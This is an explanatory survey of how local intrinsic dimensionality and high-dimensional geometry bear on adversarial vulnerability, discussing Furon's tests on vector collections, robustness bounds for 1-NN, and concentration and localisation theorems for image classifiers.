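Furon tested the whole distribution as well as its average, on six collections of vectors.

| Collection | Number of vectors | Coordinates | Estimated LID | Change of rank with a good or fair fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigANN | 1 billion | 128 | Rarely below 5 | 100 to 1 |
| DEEP | 1 billion | 96 | Often below 5 | 100 to 10 |
| MSSPACEV | 1 billion | 100 | Often below 5 | 100 to 10 |
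| MSTuring | 1 billion | 100 | Often below 5 | 100 to 10 |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 2,048 | Often above 30 | 1,000 to 1 |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 2,048 | Often above 30 | 1,000 to 1 |

DEEP contains features of images from the web, and MSSPACEV and MSTuring contain encodings of web searches and documents. The CIFAR and ImageNet vectors are features that ResNet50, a neural network for image classification, computes from each image.

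For each query, Furon found the distances to the k_x nearest neighbours and calculated the minimum perturbation, δ = 1 − t/x. The same distances gave an estimate ℓ̂ of the LID, through the Hill formula. Queries differ in their LID, so their perturbations are not directly comparable. Furon therefore converted each one to the value it would have had at ℓ = 10:

δ̃ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(ℓ̂/10).

For a query with ℓ̂ = 30, for instance, δ = 0.142 converts to 0.37, the value the basic formula gives for the same change of rank at ℓ = 10. If the theory is right, the converted values from all the queries should follow the distribution 1 − B^(1/10). They mostly do for the changes of rank in the table, though every collection's curve is slightly more or less skewed than the theoretical one, and DEEP's has more large values than expected.

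The agreement is not fully independent evidence, because δ and ℓ̂ come from the same list of distances. When k_t = 1, one of the logarithms summed in the Hill formula is ln(t/x), or ln(1 − δ), which typically makes up about 5 per cent of the sum with 100 neighbours. More importantly, if the distances follow a power law, that alone determines the distribution of δ. A good fit therefore confirms that the distances near a query in these collections behave as the theory assumes.

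The test uses no class labels, and the point that moves is a vector of features, so the test does not show that anyone can fool a classifier. Furon leaves out of scope whether an attacker could make a picture with those features.

### Where the fit breaks down

Part of the misfit comes from the size of the datasets. The distribution is a limit for infinite data, and Furon's results still differ visibly from it with a million points. Furon also cut the billion-vector collections to a tenth and a hundredth of their size and compared the fits using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative curves. The fit improved only slowly as the collections grew, as expected, because neighbour distances shrink slowly with collection size, especially at high LID.

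Errors in the estimated LID also distort the comparison, because the conversion to ℓ = 10 uses ℓ̂ in place of the true value. Furon finds that the fit is worst where ℓ̂ is below 10, and suggests that this may explain DEEP's surplus of large perturbations. Sampling error is probably not the whole explanation. Under an exact power law, the estimate from 100 neighbours has a standard error of about 10 per cent whatever the LID, and the error affects the converted perturbation only through the ratio of ℓ̂ to ℓ. Sampling error should therefore worsen the fit about equally at low and high values. The worse fit at low values suggests that the distances around those queries don't follow a single power law.

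Furon's account of the largest failures supports the same conclusion. They occurred in DEEP, MSSPACEV and MSTuring for moves from rank 100 to rank 1, where far more queries than the theory predicts needed a perturbation close to 1. The theory assumes that all the distances from a query come from a single distribution. But a web search may return a few documents that match the query, followed by many that are close only by chance, and a photograph from the web may have a few near-copies in the collection, followed by unrelated pictures.

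Suppose a query has one near-copy, a tenth as far away as its 100th neighbour, and the other neighbours follow a power law with ℓ = 5. Making the 100th neighbour the nearest takes δ = 0.9, because it has to end up closer than the copy. But the copy contributes only one of the 100 terms in the Hill formula, so it lowers the estimate only from about 5 to 4.6. At that LID, the theory predicts a median δ of 0.66, with only about 3 queries in 1,000 needing 0.9 or more.

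Furon describes the LID estimate as robust to such a mixture as long as the matches are few. This holds in this example, but less well when the LID is high. If the other neighbours had ℓ = 30, the same near-copy would lower the estimate to about 18. The theory would still predict far too small a perturbation, with a median of 0.24.

When Furon changed the target rank from 1 to 10, the large failures disappeared. This fits the explanation if the queries that failed have fewer than ten true matches each, since the tenth neighbour is then an unrelated point, like the 100th. CIFAR and ImageNet avoid the problem because they hold many pictures of each class (5,000 in CIFAR-10 and about 1,300 in ImageNet), so nearly all of a query's 1,000 nearest neighbours can be matches. Furon calls these explanations suppositions because there is no way to confirm which queries have mixed neighbourhoods.

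If the explanation is right, the theory underestimates the perturbation an attacker needs in a case that matters for security. When a copyright filter's library contains the original of an upload, the original is the closest match and the many unrelated items are farther away. To make an unrelated item the closest match, the attacker has to move the upload closer to that item than to the original, which takes a much larger perturbation than the LID around the upload would suggest.

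## From changed ranks to changed labels

In the title of their 2016 report, Amsaleg and colleagues make a claim about learning, whereas their theorems are about the order of neighbours. To get from one to the other takes an argument with two premises:

1. Where LID is high, a small relative perturbation changes which points are nearest to a query.
2. When the nearest points change, the query's label changes.
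3. So where LID is high, a small perturbation changes the label.

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on training data and robustness, makes the same inference from changed neighbour ranks to higher adversarial risk. The first premise is well supported. But the second depends on how the labels are arranged, and the theorems assume nothing about that. The conclusion also leaves out the word "relative".

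### What a fixed budget buys

In the earlier example of a million points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the typical gap between the 100th neighbour and the first was 0.147 in 10 dimensions and 0.041 in 100. In 2 dimensions it is only 0.009, even though closing it means cutting the distance to the 100th neighbour by 90 per cent. An attacker who can move a point by 0.05 would therefore usually succeed in 2 or 100 dimensions but fail in 10. The gap is widest at about 11 dimensions.

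Even this pattern depends on what we hold constant. If each coordinate keeps the same spread as we add dimensions, the ball's radius grows as √ℓ instead of staying at 1. The gap is then widest at about 25 dimensions, and in 100 dimensions it is still about 32 times as wide as in 2.

Limits on image attacks are usually absolute, such as a cap on the change to each pixel value, so we need to know how far apart the images are. Suppose an image and its 100th neighbour typically differ by 0.2 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes every value by one step of an 8-bit image, or 1/255, covers about 2 per cent of that distance. By the rank formula, this makes the neighbour the nearest only if ℓ is about 230 or more. At ℓ = 30 the attacker needs about seven steps, close to the limit of eight that researchers often set for attacks on small images. The perturbation needed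 to change the ranks can therefore be realistically small, if the LID of the images is high enough and the neighbours are no farther away than in this example.

### How far a query can move before 1-NN changes its label

The robustness radius of an input is the largest distance it can move in any direction without changing its predicted label. For a 1-NN classifier, two distances give a lower bound on this radius. Let h be the distance from the query to the nearest training point of the predicted class, and m the distance to the nearest training point of any other class. Since 1-NN predicts the label of the nearest training point, h is less than m.

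Now move the query by a distance e. By the triangle inequality, the same-class point is now at most h + e away, and every point of another class is at least m − e away. The label cannot change while h + e is less than m − e, that is, while

e < (m − h)/2.

The proof works for any distance measure, provided we use the same one for the neighbours and the perturbation. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) extends it to distances learned from data. If moving the query by e can change any learned distance by at most κ·e, the safe radius becomes (m − h)/(2κ). Euclidean distance has κ = 1.

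The bound is exact when the two training points lie on opposite sides of the query, because moving towards one then means moving directly away from the other. Otherwise, the attacker has to move the query farther. With h = 1 and m = 1.5, the bound is 0.25, but if the two points lie at right angles as seen from the query, the label changes only after a move of 0.35.

*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* also guarantees that the set of k nearest neighbours stays the same while 2κ·e is less than the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th distances. The neighbours are much easier to change than the label. Suppose ℓ = 30 and the query's first 1,000 neighbours all belong to its own class, but the 1,001st does not. At typical distances, the nearest neighbour is guaranteed to stay the same only for moves up to 0.012h, while the label is safe for moves up to 0.13h, eleven times as far.

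LID still matters in this example, because the safe distance for the label falls to 0.036h at ℓ = 100. But that comparison keeps the rank of the first other-class point fixed at 1,001, as the rank theorems do while the dataset grows. If the classes do not touch, the rank must rise as data are added, because more same-class points fall between the query and the other class. As a result, h shrinks towards zero while m settles at some positive distance, and the safe radius approaches m/2 at every value of ℓ.

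### Two parallel sheets

A simple arrangement shows how quickly that happens. Two classes lie on parallel flat sheets of dimension ℓ, a distance s apart. The query lies on one sheet, and its nearest same-class sample is at distance r within that sheet. The nearest sample on the other sheet is also offset by r, measured within that sheet from the point directly across from the query. Two random directions in a high-dimensional sheet are nearly perpendicular, so we take the two offsets to be perpendicular.

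The squared distances from the query are r² for the same-class sample and r² + s² for the other. The samples themselves are √(s² + 2r²) apart. The query changes sides when it crosses the surface halfway between them, and the distance to that surface is the difference of the squared distances divided by twice the separation of the samples:

s² / (2√(s² + 2r²)).

When samples are dense, r is close to zero and the attacker has to move a distance of s/2, to the midpoint between the sheets. The distance falls to 0.29s at r = s and to 0.07s at r = 5s. For large r it is about s²/(2.8r), so doubling the spacing of the samples halves it. Other same-class samples nearby can raise the distance by up to about 40 per cent, because the attacker has to get closer to the other class's sample than to any of them.

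LID matters here because r depends on it. If a class has n samples spread evenly over an ℓ-dimensional sheet of radius 1, the typical distance from the centre to the nearest sample is n^(−1/ℓ). Reducing that distance to 0.1 takes 100 samples in 2 dimensions, ten billion in 10, and 10^30 in 30. The table is for a million samples per class, sheets 0.1 apart and a query at the centre of its sheet. The last column gives the chance that 1-NN labels the query correctly before any attack.

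| Dimension of the sheets (ℓ) | Distance to nearest sample (r) | Cost of attack, as a share of s | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.063 | 37% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 14% | 70% |
| 30 | 0.63 | 5.6% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 4.0% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 3.6% | 99% |

Attacks need smaller perturbations as ℓ rises, but between 10 and 100 dimensions the classifier also gets about a third of unperturbed inputs wrong. The samples are so sparse there that chance differences in their distances outweigh the small extra distance to the other sheet. This looks more like a shortage of data than a specific weakness to adversarial perturbation.

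In the last row, by contrast, the 1,000 dimensions make distances bunch so tightly that the small extra distance to the other sheet puts the other class well down the ranking. About 170 same-class samples typically come before the first sample from the other class, so the classifier is nearly always right. Yet an attacker needs to move the query by only about 4 per cent of the distance between the classes. This is the combination of high accuracy and little robustness that Amsaleg and colleagues have in mind, and it follows from the geometry they describe. However, it requires a LID far above the values that Furon measured in image features.

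Adding coordinates to the surrounding space does not change the table. If we add a thousand and move the query along one of them, its squared distance to every sample grows by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, treat the general case, in which each class has its own, possibly curved, manifold. They define the decision axis as the set of points whose nearest data lie on two or more class manifolds. For two parallel sheets, it is the flat surface halfway between them. A classifier whose boundary is the decision axis resists every perturbation smaller than the distance from the data to that axis. They prove that 1-NN is also robust if each location has only one possible label and the samples are dense enough. The required density scales with the dimension of the manifolds, not the number of coordinates.

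Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compare 1-NN with adversarial training, in which a network trains on perturbed copies of its examples. These copies usually come from a small ball around each example, and they prove that this uses samples inefficiently. To see why with the two sheets, suppose every point on a sheet has a same-class sample within r, and we want correct labels for everything within 0.4s of the sheet. 1-NN achieves this if r is below about 0.45s, because the region it assigns to a sample extends far from the sheet. Balls of radius s/2, the largest that cannot overlap a ball of the other class, cover the same region only if r is at most 0.3s. The smaller spacing takes about 54 times as many samples in 10 dimensions and about 160,000 times as many in 30. A network may still label the uncovered points correctly, but its training data doesn't guarantee this.

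### When labels are uncertain

In the example of the sheets, every location has a single correct label. This isn't true of many problems. Two patients with the same test results may have different diagnoses, and some training labels are wrong.

Suppose each training point near a query has the minority label with probability p, independently of its position. With p = 0.01, the first minority point is on average the query's 100th neighbour. An attacker can change a 1-NN label by making that point the query's nearest neighbour, and the relative perturbation needed falls as LID rises. The argument from LID therefore works almost as stated in this case.

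Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri studied this situation in 2018, in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. Their benchmark is the Bayes optimal classifier, which always picks the label with the highest true probability at each location. They also define astuteness, which, as Furon explains, requires a classifier to be right about a query and every point within a chosen radius of it. They prove that where the true label probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, k-NN with a fixed k loses all its robustness as the training set grows. An attacker can find a spot arbitrarily close to the query where most of the k nearest points happen to have the wrong label.

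A larger k makes such spots rarer. If one label in ten is wrong, the chance that at least three of five given neighbours are wrong is about 1 in 117, and any region with a few thousand points will contain many such groups. For a majority of 101 neighbours, the chance is about 1 in 10^24. But the attacker can choose among many possible neighbourhoods, whose number grows with the number of data points and coordinates. Wang and colleagues therefore require k to grow at least as fast as √(d·n·log n), where d is the ambient dimension. With such a k, the robustness of k-NN approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier.

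This growth is fast, and for a million points with 10 coordinates the expression gives about 12,000 neighbours, or 1.2 per cent of the data. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values each, it gives about 41,000, most of the training set. The theorem gives only the rate of growth, so a constant factor could change these numbers a good deal. Still, they suggest that raising k is not a practical defence for images in pixel form.

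As the dataset grows, the distance to the nearest wrongly labelled point, like any neighbour distance, shrinks more slowly where LID is higher. Measured in absolute terms, the loss of robustness that Wang and colleagues describe is therefore slowest where LID is highest.

Wang and colleagues' alternative keeps k = 1 and changes the training set. They first discard enough training points that any two remaining points with different labels are at least 2r apart, where r is now the size of attack to be resisted. They try to keep the points whose neighbourhoods agree on a label. Each remaining point then has h = 0 and m of at least 2r, so the 1-NN bound gives it a safe radius of at least r. A query at distance h from its nearest remaining same-class point is safe up to r − h. Wang and colleagues guarantee that this classifier is robust in the limit of large samples. Yang, Rashtchian, Wang and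 Chaudhuri extended the pruning idea to other non-parametric classifiers in 2020.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call their theorem complementary to the result for fixed k, because theirs applies when labels are certain and the other when they are uncertain. Whether 1-NN can be robust therefore depends on whether the classes overlap, which LID does not measure. For example, if we drop the coordinate that runs from one sheet to the other, the two classes coincide and no classifier can tell them apart, but the LID at every point is still ℓ.

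### How far apart real classes are

Image classes do not seem to overlap much. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, also from 2020, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the smallest distance between training images of different classes in several standard datasets, taking distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distance was about 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.094 for SVHN, a dataset of street photographs of house numbers. The attacks they considered change each pixel value by at most 0.031, less than half of either distance. They concluded that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on these images.

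The nearest same-class point to a training image is the image itself, so h = 0 and this separation alone gives 1-NN a safe radius of at least half the distance between classes, or about 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, prove under assumptions they call reasonable that 1-NN is robust to any small perturbation of its training images.

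New images are harder, because the bound also depends on h. On raw pixels, 1-NN labels well under half of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, so for most of them the nearest training image belongs to a different class. Yang and colleagues showed only that the right boundary exists, and CIFAR-10 is like the middle rows of the two-sheet table, where the classes lie apart but the samples are too sparse for 1-NN to use the separation.

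1-NN does better with two classes instead of ten. Hagai and Weiss made 135 binary tasks by pairing the classes within CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). On average, 1-NN was more accurate under attack than TRADES, a strong form of adversarial training. If high dimension made 1-NN unusually fragile, we would not expect it to beat networks trained to resist attack. But the pairs are easy, and two-thirds of them are digits or clothes, so the average is weak evidence about large collections of varied photographs.

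The choice of distance measure also matters more for labels than it did for ranks. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider two classes on concentric spheres. If the radii are 1 and 2, the best boundary for Euclidean perturbations is 0.5 from each sphere. If the limit is instead on the change to each coordinate, the best boundary comes within about 0.15 of the inner sphere when the spheres have dimension 100, and within about 0.017 when they have dimension 10,000. A classifier that is as robust as possible by one measure can therefore be very weak by another, even though the data and their LID are the same.

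The effect of dimension on linear classifiers, which split the space with a flat boundary, also depends on the separation between classes. As Xiong and colleagues report, Bhattacharjee and co-authors compared the number of training samples needed for accuracy under attack with the number needed for ordinary accuracy. The difference grows in proportion to the number of dimensions when the perturbation is about as large as the distance between the classes, but disappears when the perturbation is much smaller. Xiong and colleagues add that there is no standard way to measure separation in a real dataset, and that reducing the number of features can also bring the classes closer together. This loss of separation may offset the benefit of lowering the dimension.

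### Beyond nearest neighbours

Deep networks do not look up neighbours, so extending the result from 1-NN to classifiers in general needs a separate argument. In the 2016 report and the 2017 paper, Amsaleg and colleagues discuss what their result implies for general classifiers. They call the retrieval setting of their 2021 paper "still relevant to classification". The draft pages in Furon's slides mention "local inversion techniques" that attack image retrieval using back-propagation, the procedure that computes how each input value affects a network's output. With these techniques, an attacker who knows the target feature vector can search for an image that produces it.

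That is a reason to think that an attacker can carry out the required move, but it does not explain why the move would change the label that a general classifier assigns. A query can become the nearest neighbour of a gibbon picture without getting much closer to it, so even a good classifier may not label the query a gibbon. If a query moves so that its 100th neighbour becomes its nearest, it ends up much closer to that neighbour at ℓ = 5, but almost as far away as before at ℓ = 100. The attack needs only a small perturbation at high LID because the distances barely have to change for their order to change. 1-NN reacts because it uses only that order, whereas a classifier whose output varies gradually with position may hardly react at all.

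The two sheets are a counterexample to the general claim. With a million samples per class, a linear classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from all the training samples would place it midway between the sheets. Its robustness radius is s/2 for every point on the sheets and in every row of the table. In 100 dimensions, the label 1-NN assigns changes after a move of about 4 per cent of s. The linear classifier is therefore about twelve times as robust as 1-NN on the same data, with the same LID. A badly placed linear boundary could also run close to one of the sheets, which would make the classifier fragile even at ℓ = 2.

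High LID alone therefore does not imply a small or a large robustness radius for a classifier that does not rank neighbours. The radius depends on where training puts the boundary. High LID could still make a good boundary harder to learn, since samples of a high-dimensional manifold are sparse, but the rank theorems do not cover learning from limited data.

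## Whether dimension alone makes attack unavoidable

Dimension alone does not make attack unavoidable. Several theorems come close to showing that it does, but each also assumes something about how the data fill the space or how training sets a network's weights. They concern labels rather than the neighbour ranks used in the LID theorems, and some hold for every possible classifier. Instead of LID, most use either the ambient dimension or the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension. In the theorems that use the gap, lower intrinsic dimension means greater risk.

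### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all probability lies close to any set that holds at least half of the probability. This is called concentration of measure. The concentration function α(ε) is the largest share of probability that can lie farther than ε from such a set, and in many of these spaces it falls exponentially as ε grows.

The unit cube, in which each of n coordinates runs from 0 to 1, is a common model for images because pixel values have the same range. Suppose we spread points evenly through the cube and divide them by whether their average coordinate is above or below 0.5. A point's distance from the dividing plane is √n times the difference between its average and 0.5. That difference shrinks as 1/√n, so the typical distance is about 0.29 for every n, and more than 99.9 per cent of points lie within 1 of the plane. But two random points are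 about √(n/6) apart, which is 23 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and 158 for the 150,528 values of a colour image 224 pixels square.

Dividing the cube differently can't make a classifier safe from attack. Isoperimetric inequalities give the minimum amount by which a set of a given volume grows when we add every point within a distance ε of it. For the cube, they imply that at least 99.4 per cent of the volume lies within a distance of 1 of any set that fills half of it.

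Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use an inequality of this kind to limit the robustness of every classifier on the cube. They consider a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest probability density of that class. It is 1 if the class's images spread evenly over the cube, and higher if they bunch together. For a random image of the class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that a move of Euclidean length at most ε makes it wrong, is at least

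1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) corrected in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*.

Points with other labels fill at least half of the cube, so all but a share e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of its volume lies within ε of them. Safe images of the class must lie in the remaining volume. Since the class's density never exceeds U, the probability that an image from the class is safe is at most U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

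For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3 per cent. In an image with 150,528 values, a move of length 1 changes each value by about 0.0026 on average, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image. The formula does not contain the ambient dimension n, which matters only because a move of fixed length becomes smaller relative to the image as the number of values grows.

This depends on measuring the move by its Euclidean length. Suppose a classifier labels images only by whether one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. Every image is within 0.5 of the boundary, both in Euclidean distance and in the largest change to any value. A Euclidean move of 0.5 is tiny for a large image, but a change of 0.5 to a single value is half its range. If each value can change by at most 0.031, an attacker can change the label of only about 6 per cent of evenly spread images. Consistent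 with this, Shafahi and colleagues find that their bound is weak on the cube when the limit is on the change to each pixel value.

An evenly spread class has a LID of n, so its intrinsic dimension equals the ambient dimension. In this case, the concentration bound and the LID theorems both imply that an attacker needs only a small move relative to the distances between data points.

### Earlier versions of the argument

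In 2018 Gilmer and co-authors studied two classes on concentric spheres. They showed that if a classifier gets even a small fixed share of one sphere wrong, typical points on that sphere are within a distance of order 1/√n of an error. Mahloujifar and co-authors extended the idea to any distribution that concentrates strongly enough. Both results apply only if the classifier makes some mistakes without an attack, because the attacker looks for a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong. The bound for the cube applies even to a perfect classifier.

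In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody analysed random strings of n bits. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) reports one of their results, that an attacker who can change on the order of √n bits can raise the error rate from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. For 10,000 bits, about 116 changes are enough.

Fawzi and co-authors used a different dimension, an intrinsic one. They assumed that a smooth function turns random Gaussian vectors into images, so the relevant dimension is the number of components in those vectors. With two equally likely labels, moving the vector a distance of 2 is enough to change the label of at least 95 per cent of the images. By comparison, two random vectors are about 14 apart if they have 100 components and about 141 apart if they have 10,000. If the function stretches distances by at most a factor L, the image moves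 by at most 2L.

This version agrees with the LID claim, since a higher intrinsic dimension makes the change needed for an attack smaller relative to the distances between the vectors. It also holds when the images occupy almost none of the pixel space. But it assumes that one continuous cloud of vectors produces all the classes, with no gap between them. The true classes must then come as close together as the classifier's regions do, and some of the changes that alter the predicted label also alter what the image shows.

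### Classes that fill very little space

The bound for the cube is weak when U, the maximum density of a class, is large. Suppose a class uses only half the range of each pixel value and so fills a cube of side 0.5. Its density is 2^n, and the bound is above zero only when ε is more than about 0.47√n. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, that is about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the full cube.

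Shafahi and colleagues discuss this limitation. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. An attack of length ε on the original image becomes an attack of length bε on the enlarged one. Conversely, a classifier can average each block of an enlarged image and treat the result as an original image. They used these two conversions to prove that enlarging the images leaves the best possible robustness unchanged, apart from the factor b. As the number of pixels rises, U rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of the higher dimension.

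Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became much easier to attack on the enlarged images. Since the best possible robustness had not changed, Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the training. With adversarial training, the networks could withstand roughly twice the perturbation each time the side of the image doubled, as the theorem allows. The researchers also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST enlarged to 56 pixels square. Images in the two sets have almost the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136), but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10's images lie near more complex, higher-dimensional surfaces, and concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels.

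*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) turned the exception into a general condition. A class has a localised distribution if most of its probability, a share of at least 1 − δ, lies in a region of volume at most C·e^(−nε), a bound that shrinks exponentially as the ambient dimension n grows. The paper calls such distributions "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localised" because the condition is the opposite of what the concentration theorems assume.

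Pal and colleagues prove that a classifier can resist Euclidean perturbations of length ε on all but a share δ of inputs only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of it lies in a region of very small volume. If the classes are equally common, every class must be localised, though the share outside the small region can be larger. The proof scales the data to fit in a ball of radius 1. The safe points of a class are those at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to that class. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volumes of sets to the volume of their sum, the safe points fill at most (1 − ε)^n of that region's volume, where n is the number of coordinates. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, this fraction is less than 10^−140, yet nearly the whole class must lie there for the classifier to be robust.

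Pal and colleagues show that localisation is enough for a robust classifier to exist if the classes are also separated. Without separation, two classes could occupy the same small region. If each class lies mostly in its own set, and these sets are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can give each label to everything within ε of that class's set. The robustness comes from the gap between the sets, and the same kind of gap made 1-NN robust when samples were dense enough. In high dimensions, large sets cannot be far apart, so well-separated classes have to be small.

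They illustrate this on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. In one class, the points' distances from a chosen point P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 from P separates them. A perturbation of 0.01 can change the label of only the 10 per cent of the first class nearest the boundary and, when n is large, almost none of the second class. If the first class were instead spread evenly over a sphere in 100,000 dimensions, at least 99.6 per cent of it would lie within 0.01 of a wrong label, according to Shafahi and colleagues' bound for spheres.

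The example also shows that localisation and LID are different properties. The first class is concentrated in a tiny part of the sphere, but its density is smooth and positive everywhere except at P. Its LID is therefore n − 1 at almost every point, the highest value a smooth density on the sphere allows. Even so, most of the class is safe from a perturbation of 0.01.

### The same pictures with more pixels

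Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested both localisation and vulnerability on three datasets of real images: VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 dishes) and ResynthDB (images from 10 image generators, where the task is to identify the generator). They reduced each picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the number of pixels changed while the subject stayed the same. At every resolution, they trained four network designs, each without a defence and with three defences, for a total of 192 networks.

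The researchers measured localisation by fitting a box around each class, with sides along the directions in which its images vary most and least. The box has volume e^(−λn), so a larger λ means stronger localisation. The average λ for VegSeed's classes rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96, and the other two datasets showed similar rises. Part of the rise may come from a shortage of data. Fitting the box requires more images than coordinates, so the researchers created at least 30,000 altered copies per class, which in VegSeed came from only 300 originals. Images at 96 pixels a side have 27,648 coordinates, so the shortest sides of the box probably reflect the number of originals as well as real variation within the class.

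Even the lowest of these average values makes the bound for the cube useless. At λ = 0.80, the bound is above zero only if the perturbation's mean squared error (the average squared change in pixel value) exceeds about 0.25, which is equivalent to changing every value by half its range. The attacks in the study mostly needed mean squared errors between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, or less.

The theorem therefore does not establish whether these images are easy to attack. In practice, attacks succeeded with a smaller mean squared error at higher resolution. The team measured the error at which an attack succeeded on 90 per cent of the images that a network had classified correctly. From 64 to 400 pixels a side, this error for the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB.

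Mean squared error is the squared Euclidean length divided by the number of values, and that number rises 39-fold between these two resolutions. Multiplying by it and taking the square root gives the Euclidean length, which is the measure in the theorems:

| Networks | Mean squared error, 64 pixels | Mean squared error, 400 pixels | Euclidean length, 64 pixels | Euclidean length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
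| VegSeed, most robust | 667 × 10⁻⁶ | 43 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, most robust | 316 × 10⁻⁶ | 57 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, most robust | 71 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| VegSeed, CLIP without defence | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.17 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The Euclidean length rises in every row. For the undefended network based on CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on images and captions, the mean squared error falls about tenfold while the Euclidean length roughly doubles. On Food-30, the length rises for all 16 combinations of network design and defence, but on ResynthDB it falls for seven and barely changes for an eighth.

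If the content of two pictures stays the same, the Euclidean distance between them grows in proportion to the side length of the image, which is a factor of 6.25 from 64 to 400 pixels. The perturbations in the table grow by a smaller factor, so they shrink relative to the distances between images. The experiment therefore supports the claim that relative vulnerability rises with resolution, but it doesn't show that an attacker with a fixed Euclidean budget usually does better on larger images.

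The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of network inputs, because CLIP resizes every picture to 224 pixels a side and so always receives 150,528 values. Higher resolution gives the attacker more values to change and the picture more fine detail, and either could explain the fall in mean squared error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the images or the design of the networks.

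The bound for the cube also extends to targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. If the region with that label fills a thousandth of the cube, reaching it adds at most about 1.5 to the Euclidean length of the perturbation. This theorem also assumes a limit on U, so it has little bearing on localised classes. On Food-30, targeted attacks needed on average 3.6 times the mean squared error of untargeted ones for images 64 pixels a side, and 2.6 times for images 400 pixels a side.

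### Directions in which the data do not vary

The concentration theorems concern whether any robust classifier exists. Another explanation for adversarial vulnerability is that training produces a fragile classifier even when a robust one exists. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, attribute this to the gap between the ambient dimension D and the intrinsic dimension d. They estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 28 for CIFAR-10, whose images each have 3,072 pixel values.

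Perturbations can be on-manifold or off-manifold. An on-manifold perturbation keeps the input on the surface where the data lie, for example by redrawing a handwritten 5 until it looks like a 3. An off-manifold perturbation moves the input away from that surface, for example by slightly changing background pixels that are the same in every training image. A person still sees a 5 after the background changes, but the network has had no training examples of such inputs.

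The earlier example of two parallel sheets, a distance s apart, shows how this can happen. The linear classifier midway between them, with a robustness radius of s/2, uses only the direction from one sheet to the other. Now add g unused coordinates, which are zero for all the data, and give the classifier a weight of 0.1 on each, compared with a weight of 1 on the useful direction. It labels all the data exactly as before. But its robustness radius falls to

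(s/2)/√(1 + 0.01g).

The table compares this classifier with 1-NN, using the same sheets and samples as before and 1,101 coordinates in total.

| Dimension of the sheets (ℓ) | Unused coordinates (g) | Cost of attack on 1-NN, as a share of s | Cost of attack on the linear classifier, as a share of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,090 | 14% | 14% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 4.0% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.6% | 35% |

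On the same data, 1-NN becomes easier to attack and the linear classifier becomes harder to attack as the intrinsic dimension ℓ rises, so the LID claim and the claim about the dimension gap can both hold. 1-NN depends on distances between points along the sheets, and those distances become more similar as ℓ rises. The linear classifier is vulnerable along coordinates in which the data never vary, and when the total number of coordinates is fixed, a higher ℓ leaves fewer of them. At ℓ = 10, these unused coordinates account for 92 per cent of the squared length of the smallest successful attack on the linear classifier. Moving along them does not affect 1-NN, because it leaves the neighbour ranking unchanged.

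Gradient training changes the first layer's weights only along directions in which the training inputs have some component, so weights on coordinates that are always zero keep their random starting values. Melamed and co-authors based a 2023 result on this. Haldar and colleagues reply that the effect disappears if training runs to convergence, because the other weights keep growing and the starting values become negligible in comparison.

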